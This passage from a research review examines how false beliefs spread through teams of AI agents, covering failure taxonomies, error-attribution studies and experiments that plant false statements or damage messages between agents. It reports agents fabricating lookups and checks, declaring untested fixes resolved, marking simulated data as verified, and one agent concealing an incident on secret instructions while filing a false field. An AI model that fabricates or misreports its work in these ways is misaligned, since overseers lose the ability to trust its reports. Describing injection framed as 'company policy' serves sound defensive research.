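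That may well be right, but the failed and successful debates were labelled differently. For the failures, the model was asked to explain why the debate had failed. For the successes, it was not told the outcome and listed whatever errors it could support with a quotation. A labeller who knows that the agents were wrong is more likely to describe their agreement as premature.

The paper's appendix contains a fairer test. To train a warning system, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect debate on each of 152 questions and had a model label all 304 debates without being shown the outcomes. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. This test used a somewhat stricter definition and a different labelling model, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the original gap of 71% against 20% nearly disappeared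 once the questions were matched and the outcomes hidden, so much of it probably came from differences in question difficulty and from labelling with the outcomes visible. The researchers didn't label persistent wrong framing in this smaller set, so they haven't tested its gap of 60% against 8% in the same way.

Other results in the paper depend only on the agents' answers. On the six datasets other than programming, the majority was right after the first round in 38.7% of debates, and the final answer was right in 55.8%. Teams that began with a wrong majority reached the right answer about a third of the time, while teams that began with a correct majority ended with a wrong answer about 9% of the time. Discussion therefore raised accuracy overall. The exception was ethical judgements, where the first majority was right in 70.5% of debates and the final answer in only 61.5%. The agents had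 no documents or tools to consult, so an agent that doubted the majority could only argue against it.

Stated confidence was a weak indicator of whether a debate had ended correctly. On average, it rose by about ten points to 89 in debates that ended wrongly, and by about five points to 93 in those that ended correctly. A later agent that reads "90% confident" in a shared file learns very little about whether the answer is correct.

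These debates involved no shared files, blackboards or lasting memory, which Pitre and colleagues list as a limitation. The agents also had two advantages that the Lisbon scheduler lacked. Each knew the whole question and had given its own answer before it saw any other.

### Agents that share only messages

The most recent of the three taxonomies, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), is based on much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. It draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents that worked for different people or organisations. The 488 scenarios included legal work, customer records, security incidents and price negotiations. Some pairs of agents had the same goal and others had opposing ones. Each agent ran in a closed environment with its own documents, tools and passwords. The agents shared no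 files and could only send each other messages.

The taxonomy, A²-Failures, has 20 modes. The researchers tagged events automatically, described behaviour in their own words until no new types appeared, and compared the important tags with the logs of each agent's environment. This last step is unusual, and it is valuable here because when an agent wrote that it had no access to a document, the researchers could check whether that was true.

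No agent in any run re-fetched a document or re-queried a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they either accepted claims about the world outside their own environment or disputed them using information they already had.

The setup explains part of this. Many of the documents were private, so an agent often couldn't have opened the source, although it could have asked for the original or consulted someone else. The researchers also warn that automatic tagging may have missed things. Their summary, "zero verification", overstates what their transcripts show, since several agents compare a claim with their own records and object. In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent pointed out that the compromised machine named in its log was not the one the lead agent had isolated. The lead, following secret instructions to cover something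 up, refused to change course. The analyst then wrote a report that named the right machine in the text but entered the lead's choice in the field for the isolated machine. In the terms used earlier, the text mentions the false claim and the field adopts it, so a program that reads only the field will miss the objection.

An honest error spread through a group of agents that needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final. One agent could reach the internet through its command line, but its built-in browsing tool was blocked. After two refused attempts, it told the others that it had no usable access, and the team filed no correct answer. In another run, no agent had access, and two of them reported this to each other. One concluded that "two independent agents, two independent checks" had settled the matter, and this time it was correct. Agents in the two situations exchange almost the same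 messages. The difference is whether anyone has tried the command line, and a report of "no access" doesn't include that information.

Agents also introduced false statements by writing that documents had not been provided when another agent had them. In one legal task, the lead agent's memo listed an expert report as missing, although the lead had not contacted any of the other three agents, one of which had the report. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1 because it was graded on its content, most of which the lead could write from its own files. A later reader of the memo would think the expert report was unavailable and would have no reason to look for it.

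These agents had no shared memory, so unchecked trust can't depend on having one. Replacing a common plan with direct messages would limit how long an error lasts and how many agents read it, but each recipient would apparently be just as ready to believe it. The runs can't show whether agents would check more often if the source were a file they could open in one step, as it was for the Lisbon checker.

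Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the procedure includes checking. If anything, this overstates the reliability of a team with several fallible agents, because under the serial formula the team is less reliable than any of its members. Agents did check when the procedure required it. In a software release scenario, one agent had to compare submitted versions numerically with a reference, and it rejected the first and approved a later one.

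Two of the modes come close to what happened in Lisbon. "No re-check" describes the scheduler's failure, and "filing on unchecked corroboration", which means treating another agent's report of the evidence as the evidence, describes the checker's. In their comparison with MAST, the researchers place both under missing or incomplete verification. A²-Failures therefore has terms for individual steps of a cascade, but it too has no term for the whole sequence.

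### Catalogues for practitioners

Risk catalogues used by organisations that deploy agents tend to define failures by how they arise. Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the Australian government, define a cascading reliability failure as one in which an agent's erratic mistakes spread through the network and other agents reinforce them. They distinguish it from two related failures. In conformity bias, agents repeat and strengthen each other's claims until the group is sure of something that no member had much confidence in at first. In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models independently make the same mistake, as when five fraud detectors derived from one model all miss the same new scheme.

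These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More varied models might help against a monoculture, and keeping answers private until every agent has committed to one might help against conformity. But all three mechanisms can end with five agents agreeing on the same false statement, and telling them apart requires knowing what each agent would have concluded alone. The first round of a debate records this, but the trace of an ordinary project usually doesn't.

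The same report includes a hypothetical case in which no agent writes anything false. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean repaired and tells residents to use electricity as normal, and the extra demand causes a second blackout. The error begins when the second agent misreads the message, so checking the original message against the grid data would have found nothing wrong.

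*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a follow-up by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), comes closest to naming cascading errors through shared memory directly. Its category of "propagation and contagion" includes a wrong belief that spreads from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues selected failure modes by the evidence available and didn't count cases, so the report defines this failure but doesn't give its frequency.

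Catalogues based on software faults define memory failure differently. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a category for memory problems, which covers storage, retrieval and use. It also lists communication problems, such as a handoff that arrived empty because the software had added the user's message to the history too late. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* collects industry lists, including one for vector databases (a common form of retrieval database) that names write conflicts and stale reads. An engineer using these categories would find nothing to report about the Lisbon plan, because the software stored the wrong date and returned it unchanged.

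### From frequencies to causes

Counting labels can show that a type of failure exists and suggest where to look for its causes, but it is much weaker evidence that the failure made a run go wrong. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's failure modes to agents that carry out investigations with newer models, and counted the runs that contained each one. Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

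Better checking might have saved many of the failed runs, but the incorrect checks found in them don't establish this. A check counts as incorrect here if it approves erroneous output, and failed runs contain more erroneous output to approve. Difficult tasks also lead to both more mistakes and worse checks. With GPT-OSS-120B, half of the successful runs also contained an incorrect check, so an incorrect check is far from enough to make a run fail.

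The order of events is weak evidence of what caused an error. Pitre and colleagues found that agents ignored a tool's result 2.8 times as often after a premature consensus as at the same stage of debates without one. Agreement may make agents disregard evidence, or some questions may confuse the models from the start, so that they both agree too early and mishandle the evidence. In the same data, debates that ended after one round were right 82% of the time and longer ones 46% of the time, because easy questions produce agreement sooner. Cutting every debate short would hardly make the answers better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also found that errors under one label can have many different origins, so a label doesn't show where an error began.

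Changing one feature of a team and running it on the same questions gives stronger causal evidence. When Pitre and colleagues did this, increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, even though the larger teams also contained larger models, which ought to have helped. Based on the published figures, three-agent teams adopted the correct answer in about 41% of cases where only a minority had it at the start, compared with only 12% for seven-agent teams. Each additional agent may bring the right answer into the discussion, but it also makes a wrong majority larger and apparently more persuasive.

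Giving the agents retrieval, which let them look up source material, had a far greater effect. On questions that require combining several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. The researchers chose which teams had retrieval and compared them on the same questions, so retrieval caused the drop. This doesn't show that the agents used the sources to correct each other. Agents without retrieval had to answer from what the model had learned in training, and many of them must have started with a wrong answer or none. Some of the improvement probably came from having fewer errors to correct, and the overall failure rates don't show how much.

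## Tracing errors from their origin in recorded runs

Comparing teams with and without retrieval shows what prevents failures on average. Anyone who wants to repair a particular team also has to find where its errors begin, which a failure label doesn't show. Replacing the Lisbon checker, for example, would leave "Venue confirmed for 5 April" in the plan for other agents to read.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the carriers, which only pass it on, and from the symptom, where the failure becomes visible. In the Lisbon example, the first agent's misreading introduces the error, the schedule and the summary carry it, and the symptom might not appear until guests arrive a month early. A log can also contain mistakes unrelated to the failure. *BLADE* (2026)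 notes that agents may later correct a faulty handoff, or that the handoff may not affect the outcome. Finding the origin therefore means asking how the run would have gone if a given step had been right.

### The decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus built for this purpose, called Who&When. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Of these runs, 58 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal agent. In the other 126, a manager agent assembled a team of named experts for each question.

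Three people read the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step of each run. A step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the run continue from there, would have turned failure into success. Where several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

i* = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }.

In the Lisbon example, both the misreading and the checker's failure to open the letter qualify, and the definition selects the misreading because it came first. The annotators didn't rerun anything, so they had to imagine how the corrected runs would have gone. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

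Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of these runs in *DoVer* and considered the labels of 14 uncertain. In nine of the 14, the team had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In five, blame was hard to divide between agents, as when an orchestrator told the web surfer to click on a control that didn't exist and the surfer clicked on an unrelated one. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. They also edited suspect messages and plans and reran the teams from that point. This turned between 18% and 28% of failed attempts on two sets of questions into successes. Different edits could each make the same run succeed, so some failures have no single decisive step.

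This uncertainty also affects tests of whether models can trace errors. Zhang and colleagues' best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5, it matched the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones.

Newer corpora avoid the labelling problem by planting an error at a known step, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that planted errors can be too easy to recognise. In one set of 311 runs, a simple word-based classifier found every planted error using each step in isolation, while GPT-4.1 found 59% using the whole run. On another corpus, a similar classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Part of that gap comes from differences between the tasks. Agents in an experiment might still notice a planted error more easily than one of their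 own, or respond to it differently.

### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors from beginning to end in runs that failed naturally. The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude read the full logs of 88 failed runs from Who&When and seven from the dataset behind MAST. For each run, Claude recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, where agents reused the resulting false state, whether anything in the log contradicted that state, and what the agents did about it. "False state" here includes bad plans and garbled instructions as well as false statements.

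The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run, or five to six steps, though in one case it was 126 steps. In 74 of the 95 runs, the team kept the false state and reused it.

The step that the model identified as the error's origin matched the human annotators' decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the annotators labelled acted on it. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, so if correcting the earlier step would have been enough, the annotators should have labelled that step. In each of those 37 runs, then, either a second error would have made the run fail anyway, or the annotators or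 the model chose the wrong step.

The table shows how the faults arose in all 95 runs and in the 44 that the model also gave the MAST label "incorrect verification".

| Kind of origin | What happened | All runs | Incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Wrong choice despite adequate information | 40 | 16 |
| Fabrication | An agent asserted something it had not observed | 25 | 16 |
| Integration | An agent misread or dropped what it had observed | 10 | 4 |
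| Coordination | A handoff went wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Interface | A tool or its connection was faulty | 7 | 0 |
| Specification | The original brief was defective | 4 | 2 |
| Environment | An outside system was faulty | 1 | 0 |

The Lisbon misreading is an integration error, a category that accounts for about one origin in ten. Fabrication was more common. Some agents reported a lookup or check they had never performed, and others passed a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" and the tool reported success. An agent that later reads the result in a notes file can't tell an invented figure from a misread one. The failure appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with five after a fabrication, but there were only ten misread observations.

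"Incorrect verification" covered five kinds of origin, and each needs a different check. A checker can expose a fabricated fact by asking for its source. After a bad handoff, it would have to compare the task it received with the user's original question, because otherwise it can make no mistakes of its own and still approve an answer to the wrong question.

### Evidence that agents left unused

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence appeared before the fault occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had it in its input and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

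One of MAST's examples shows how this can happen within a single handoff, when a planning agent took mock test output for a real result. The team was fixing a slider in a plotting library. An executor agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, but nobody operated it, so the only real output was a message about fonts. The executor nevertheless reported that the problem "has been resolved", and ended its report with the remark "The above output is just an example". The planner received the false claim and the warning in the same message, but adopted only the claim. It thanked the executor for the results, declared the fix tested and finished the task.

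The Lisbon checker would have had to open another document to find its mistake. In these 60 runs, an agent already had the evidence, so the effort of fetching it can't explain why nobody used it. The evidence may look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, since the annotating model was looking for the cause of a known failure. The collection also contains only failed runs, which leaves out teams that used contrary evidence and succeeded, so the 88% is not the general rate at which agents ignore such evidence.

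An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agent that had erred or its orchestrator raised the flag in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. Teams responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. No response removed all of the false state, but four removed part of it.

New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. Suppose a caterer tells the Lisbon team that the venue has no event on 5 April. The orchestrator notices that the catering task is stuck and has an agent try another caterer. The shared plan still lists 5 April, so the second caterer gives the same answer. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected such loops using its progress ledger, but detecting a loop doesn't show which of the team's beliefs is wrong.

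The lack of a successful response is not very surprising, because the researchers traced only faults whose consequences reached the final failure, and a fault that agents had completely removed would be unlikely to qualify. The same runs also contain successful repairs. In most of the 11 runs where the model placed the origin after the human label, the labelled step was a real error that agents had since corrected, and a different error caused the failure. The more informative result is that about a third of the teams tried to respond to trouble but missed its cause.

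The paper uses a calculation with invented numbers to show how much an effective response to false states would help. At each step, a clean run acquires a false state with probability 3%, and a run with a false state fails permanently with probability 5%. If nothing removes the false state, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If the agents remove it with probability 25% per step, about 60% do.

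### Runs that recovered

Estimating how often agents recover from mistakes requires successful runs as well as failed ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 single-agent runs, both successes and failures, in which people had marked the first mistake. After that mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs.

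Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents that fixed software overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed what their reasoning had missed. Agents that operated a computer through a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they rarely got feedback that could confirm a repair. A shared plan is closer to the terminal work, or worse, because no test fails when someone writes the wrong date in it.

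Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. Looking for the point where the error entered may be the wrong approach for such runs. But the agents in this study worked alone, so these figures don't show whether working with other agents makes recovery more or less likely.

### How far the records can be trusted

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does not report how well its annotating model agrees with people. Even people find the task difficult. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which labelled a similar collection, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Models may be considerably worse, since the best of six that Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs.

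On the long Magentic-One runs, the step the model marked as the error's origin was within one step of Who&When's human label 45% of the time. A random guess in a run of 32 steps would be that close about 9% of the time. The finding that faults enter early is therefore probably more reliable than the division of faults into kinds, which the researchers expect a human check to change.

They also found in the raw Who&When logs that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which then crashed. In 25 of these, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of them. About 16 of the 95 annotated runs ended this way. The agents in those runs may well have held false beliefs, but it is hard to know whether the runs would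 have failed without the crash.

All the tasks were questions or programming problems in closed test environments, so the records also can't show what happens when an agent acts on a false belief in the outside world, for instance by sending out invitations.

The study's categories don't fully separate shared memory from an agent's private notes. In 71 runs, the first false state was in what the researchers call task and knowledge state, which includes plans, summaries and an individual agent's memory. In only 11 was it in coordination state, which covers shared memory, messages and handoffs. In ten of those 11, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so every expert worked from the same wrong brief. Some of the plans and fact lists in the 71 runs were probably read by several agents too, which would make them shared memory as defined here.

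The researchers also use "contamination" more broadly, for any false state that the team keeps and reuses, even if only the agent that produced it does so. Not all of the 74 runs therefore involve one agent adopting another's error, though the most common path did cross between agents, from a belief to a message to another agent's action. The runs are good evidence that errors persist and move through teams, but they don't show how often an agent that reads a false entry will adopt it.

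### Disturbing the input documents

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) studied agents that communicated through a shared workspace. A coordinator chose which specialist worked next, and each specialist read earlier results from the workspace and added its own. The teams answered 32 questions that came with spreadsheets, documents, images or recordings.

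The researchers ran each task normally and again after altering the material extracted from the attached file. For example, they swapped table columns, changed numbers in a document or put a watermark over an image. They kept the instructions, tools and random seeds the same. This produced 614 pairs of runs with three models (GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B).

To compare two logs, they reduced each event to its outline, such as which agent the coordinator chose, which tool an agent called and whether the call succeeded. They then counted the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one sequence into the other, and divided by the length of the longer one:

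d = edits needed / length of the longer log.

If the first log has three events and the second has the same three plus six more, d is 6/9, or 0.67. Identical sequences give 0. The next table shows how often the sequence of actions and the outcome changed.

| | Same outcome | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequence of actions | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different sequence of actions | 40.3% | 39.9% |

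In 44.8% of the pairs, the disturbance did not change the outcome, but in nine out of ten of those the team took a different route, which scoring only the outcome would miss. In one case, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened a run from three steps to nine, though it reached the same answer. Runs that took a different route to the same outcome used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the undisturbed run.

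The opposite case, in which the outcome changes but the sequence of actions does not, is more dangerous. When one image had a watermark, the same agents used the same tools in the same order but left some fractions out of the answer. These runs cost no more than usual, so an alarm for retries, failed tools or high spending would have missed them. Other errors stayed hidden for part of the run. For example, a slightly altered number could pass through extraction and validation without changing the team's behaviour until an agent used it in a calculation.

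Mazhar and colleagues describe the detours as recoveries, but they count any outcome that matches the undisturbed run as a recovery, even if it was wrong. They report that 76% of the cheapest disturbed runs and 84% of the most expensive ones gave wrong answers, so many "recovered" teams may well have repeated a mistake they had made with the clean file. Ordinary variation probably also accounts for some of the changed routes. When the researchers repeated undisturbed runs, most pairs matched exactly, but about a quarter differed by 0.12 or more.

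Several of the disturbances, such as blurring an image or deleting a section, removed information without adding anything false. The comparison also ignores what agents wrote, so a wrong number in the workspace leaves d at 0 as long as the agents continue in the same order, no matter how many of them adopt it.

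## Experiments that plant a false statement in a team

To measure how many agents adopt an error, researchers have to know which false statement to look for, so they plant one and follow it through the team. Comparing the sequences of actions in two runs can't show how many agents adopted a wrong number. In some experiments the planted statement reached every agent, while in others the last agent's answers scored better than the first agent's. Much of this apparent disagreement depends on whether the other agents had any way of recognising the error, and on whether the researchers counted agents that only reported it.

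### A false notice in the instructions

Besides fitting their contagion model, Xie and colleagues tested six common frameworks for building agent teams. They gave one agent a notice that a data source had moved, which sounded plausible but was out of date, like many notes in real project files. The teams had three or four agents with roles such as product manager, engineer and reviewer, and each agent's output went into a shared record that others could read later.

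In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had. The notice moved down a chain one agent at a time, but in a mesh, or from the hub of a star, it could reach most of the team within two or three steps. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it.

These figures don't show how often agents adopt a false sentence from a shared file. To start every run from the same error, the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and that models learn to follow. An agent that repeats those instructions hasn't failed to check a colleague's work. Its teammates then read a confident statement that they probably had nothing to check against. The Lisbon scheduler was in much the same position, but the agent that misread the letter still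 had the letter to check.

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into the messages between agents and checked whether it affected the team's final product. They ran each combination of framework and task type 60 times. When they stated the claim on its own, the share of final products containing the error was near zero for most combinations and far higher for only one, the framework MetaGPT on maths problems, at 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the error reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32% to 52%.

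Those last runs simulated deliberate attacks, but wording may matter for honest mistakes too. "Venue confirmed for 5 April" sounds like a settled decision, and an agent may treat it differently from "the venue seems to be booked for 5 April". The message test used different claims from the first experiment and scored products instead of agents, so it can't show exactly how much difference the system prompt made. It does show that full infection is far from the usual result of a false sentence in a message.

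How far the error spread also depended on which agent had it. In two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a notice planted in the orchestrator at the hub infected 100% of the team. The same notice planted in a worker's instructions infected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An orchestrator's mistake spreads further than a worker's in these teams because the workers read the orchestrator's output and not each other's.

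The two low figures are odd, though, because a single infected worker would already make up 25% of a four-agent team. If the rates are average shares of the team, as in the first experiment, then in many runs even the worker with the notice in its own instructions never repeated it. LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next, and it may not have called on that worker. So part of the apparent protection may come from workers that contributed little, and a hub that reads a worker's false report might be less likely to stop it than the figures suggest.

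Xie and colleagues also varied when they introduced a correction. When it came at step 2, runs accumulated 1.0 rounds of erroneous text on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They describe this as "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. But the measure counts erroneous text written before the correction, so it would be higher for later corrections even if they all worked immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents resist late corrections more than early ones.

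### Debate compared with a plain vote

A team can look resistant to an error only because most of its members never saw it. Suppose an agent answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time after reading a false passage. If one of three such agents reads the passage and all three answer independently, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time, because the two unaffected agents usually outvote the third. If a team that discusses the question also scores 85%, discussion was no more accurate than voting. The vote is right 33% of the time when two agents read the passage, and 10% when all three do.

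Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real models in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They used three open-weight models and three kinds of question: commonsense puzzles with two possible answers, judgements of whether an act was ethical, and factual questions that took several steps to answer. A language model wrote false passages for each question, and the debates used only those that two other models had confirmed as misleading. Three copies of one model then debated for up to five turns. One, two or all three received the passage, with no warning that it might be false. For each debate, the researchers also had three copies of the same model answer independently, gave the passage to the same number of copies, and took the majority answer.

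With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On the ethical questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debaters voted at the end. With two or three misled agents, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points when the debaters voted and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the consensus. Llama 3.3 benefited on fewer kinds of question than the other two models, and on the commonsense puzzles its debates scored 7 points below the independent vote.

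It isn't clear why debate helps when all three agents have read the same false passage and none has better evidence. The agents may have returned to what they knew from training when they had to defend their answers. They could also reason at much greater length, since a debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for three separate answers. A single agent might have recovered just as well by using as many tokens to reconsider its own answer, but the experiment didn't test this. Even after debating, teams in which all three agents had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read it.

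Becker and colleagues also found that the misled agent won over more teammates mainly because it disagreed with them more often. It differed from a given teammate in 50% to 93% of cases after the first turn, while two agents without the passage differed in 7% to 39%. When an agent without the passage disagreed with the misled agent, it switched to that agent's answer no more often than to any other dissenter's.

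Speaking order had a large effect. The other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misled agent spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. When the next turn begins, the last speaker's message is the one the others have read most recently. The newest entry in a shared file might have a similar advantage, although nobody tested that here.

True information had some advantage over false. On the commonsense puzzles, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding damage. The gap was smaller on factual questions and absent for one of the models. Sharing can therefore be worthwhile even if some of what agents share is wrong.

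In a further set of debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misled agents that began with a wrong answer held the right one at their last turn. The team's answer could still be right because the other agents outvoted them, which is good enough for a single question. In a long project, however, an outvoted agent that hasn't changed its answer may later write the error into a plan or a notes file, which the team doesn't vote on.

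The passages were unusually effective. On the two kinds of question with only two possible answers, the confirmed passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the unconfirmed ones. But the questions also made the passages easier to resist than false statements would be in much real work, because an agent without the passage could usually answer from general knowledge. The Lisbon scheduler could not have worked out the date of the workshop that way.

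### Damaged messages

An agent can also receive a false or incomplete statement because a correct one was damaged on the way. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed, shortened or altered them, or delivered an outdated version. They ran 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work, with three models and three team structures. They applied 15,882 faults and compared the results with undisturbed runs of the same tasks.

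In 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with logs complete enough to check, there was no immediate warning: an agent accepted the damaged message, the work continued, and the task failed later. The rate varied widely with the type of fault, as the table shows. The examples apply each fault to the Lisbon team.

| Fault | Example | Share of failures without immediate warning |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | The summary arrives without some of its evidence | 76.2% |
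| Content altered | "4 May" arrives as "5 April" | 26.3% |
| Outdated message delivered | An old schedule arrives again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | The scheduler never receives its task | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | No summary arrives in time | 0% |

The software or the next agent can notice a missing message, but a shortened one is harder to detect because it still looks like a message and the receiving agent may not know what it should have contained.

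But Zhou and colleagues sometimes required more than a correct answer for success. In one run on a discussion forum, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team still gave the expected final answer, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing. Some of the silent failures are therefore failures to document an answer, which is a real problem for anyone who must check it later but is different from believing something false.

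The effect of a fault also depended on the task, so no single number describes how vulnerable a team is to a damaged message. In one team structure, altering the evidence made 99.6% of shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of software repair runs. Removing part of the evidence made 53% of shopping runs and 100% of software repair runs fail.

The largest difference was between team structures. "Flat" teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for teams in a chain and 3.2% for teams under a supervisor. The name is a little misleading, because a flat team was the same chain with one extra link that carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. The researchers damaged the evidence passing through the chain and left the direct copy intact. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults at the last handoff. Their success rate was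 about 66 percentage points higher when evidence was lost there, and at least 41 points higher when it was altered. For faults at earlier stages, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

A second copy helps when a statement is damaged in transit, but it wouldn't have helped in the Lisbon case. The first agent misread the date before it wrote anything, so both copies would have given 5 April. The experiment tests whether a true statement reaches its reader intact, so it can't show what happens to a statement that was false when the agent wrote it.

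The website administration tasks offer a closer parallel. In 110 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, teams without the extra link lost a result that an agent had just requested from the website. In 82 of these runs, the team later received another table from the site because the agent was still browsing, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the same teams lost the evidence after browsing had ended, they never obtained it again. Returning to the source repaired most of the losses when the work still included a step for doing so, but the Lisbon team's plan had no step for reopening the letter.

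Experiments with other faults give a different ranking of team structures. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) describes six systems in which researchers introduced mistakes into the agents' own responses. Performance fell least in hierarchical teams, by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. In these hierarchical teams, two agents under a leader exchanged messages with each other. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the worker reported to the supervisor and had no other worker to consult. Knowing that a team is hierarchical is therefore of little use in judging its safety without also knowing which agents can question which others.

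In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested three team designs with 15 types of fault, which they introduced by changing prompts, rewriting agents' responses or interfering with the delivery of messages. The faults included invented facts, forgotten information and wrong values in tool calls. Teams that worked in loops, and so could go back and revise, neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused a collapse in straight-line workflows. This supports the point about website tasks, since a team working in a loop has several chances to encounter evidence against an error.

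One of the 15 types, "blind trust", closely resembles the central problem of shared memory. Jia and colleagues created it by instructing an agent to accept everything from a particular teammate as absolute truth. This lets researchers study the damage such trust does, but not how often agents trust each other without being told to.

They also show how an agent can notice a problem without finding the error that caused it. A user wants a silk scarf, but the experimenters' software changes the order to wool socks. The shop returns an error message saying it can't find wool socks. One agent then rereads the user's request and orders the silk scarf. Another treats the socks as the real request, looks for something similar, buys a wool scarf and reports success.

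Stronger models were better at reasoning about the meaning of a message, but more vulnerable to faults in their prompts because they followed instructions more strictly. This strictness may have contributed to the full infection in Xie and colleagues' first experiment, where the false notice was in a system prompt. It could also make a mistake in a shared plan more harmful than the same mistake in a message, since agents usually read a plan as instructions.

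### Errors that shrink along a chain

Agents also make errors that no experimenter planted, and passing an answer along can remove some of them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten encyclopaedic topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent wrote its own version after receiving the original question and all the earlier answers. Software split each answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. In 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

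The score did not rise from the first agent to the last, as it should have if errors always grew when agents passed them on. But this is also a comparison between models, because GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. GPT-5.3's average score across the main experiment is exactly the average for the first agents in the two kinds of chain, Llama 3's is exactly the score for the third agents, and the row counts match too.

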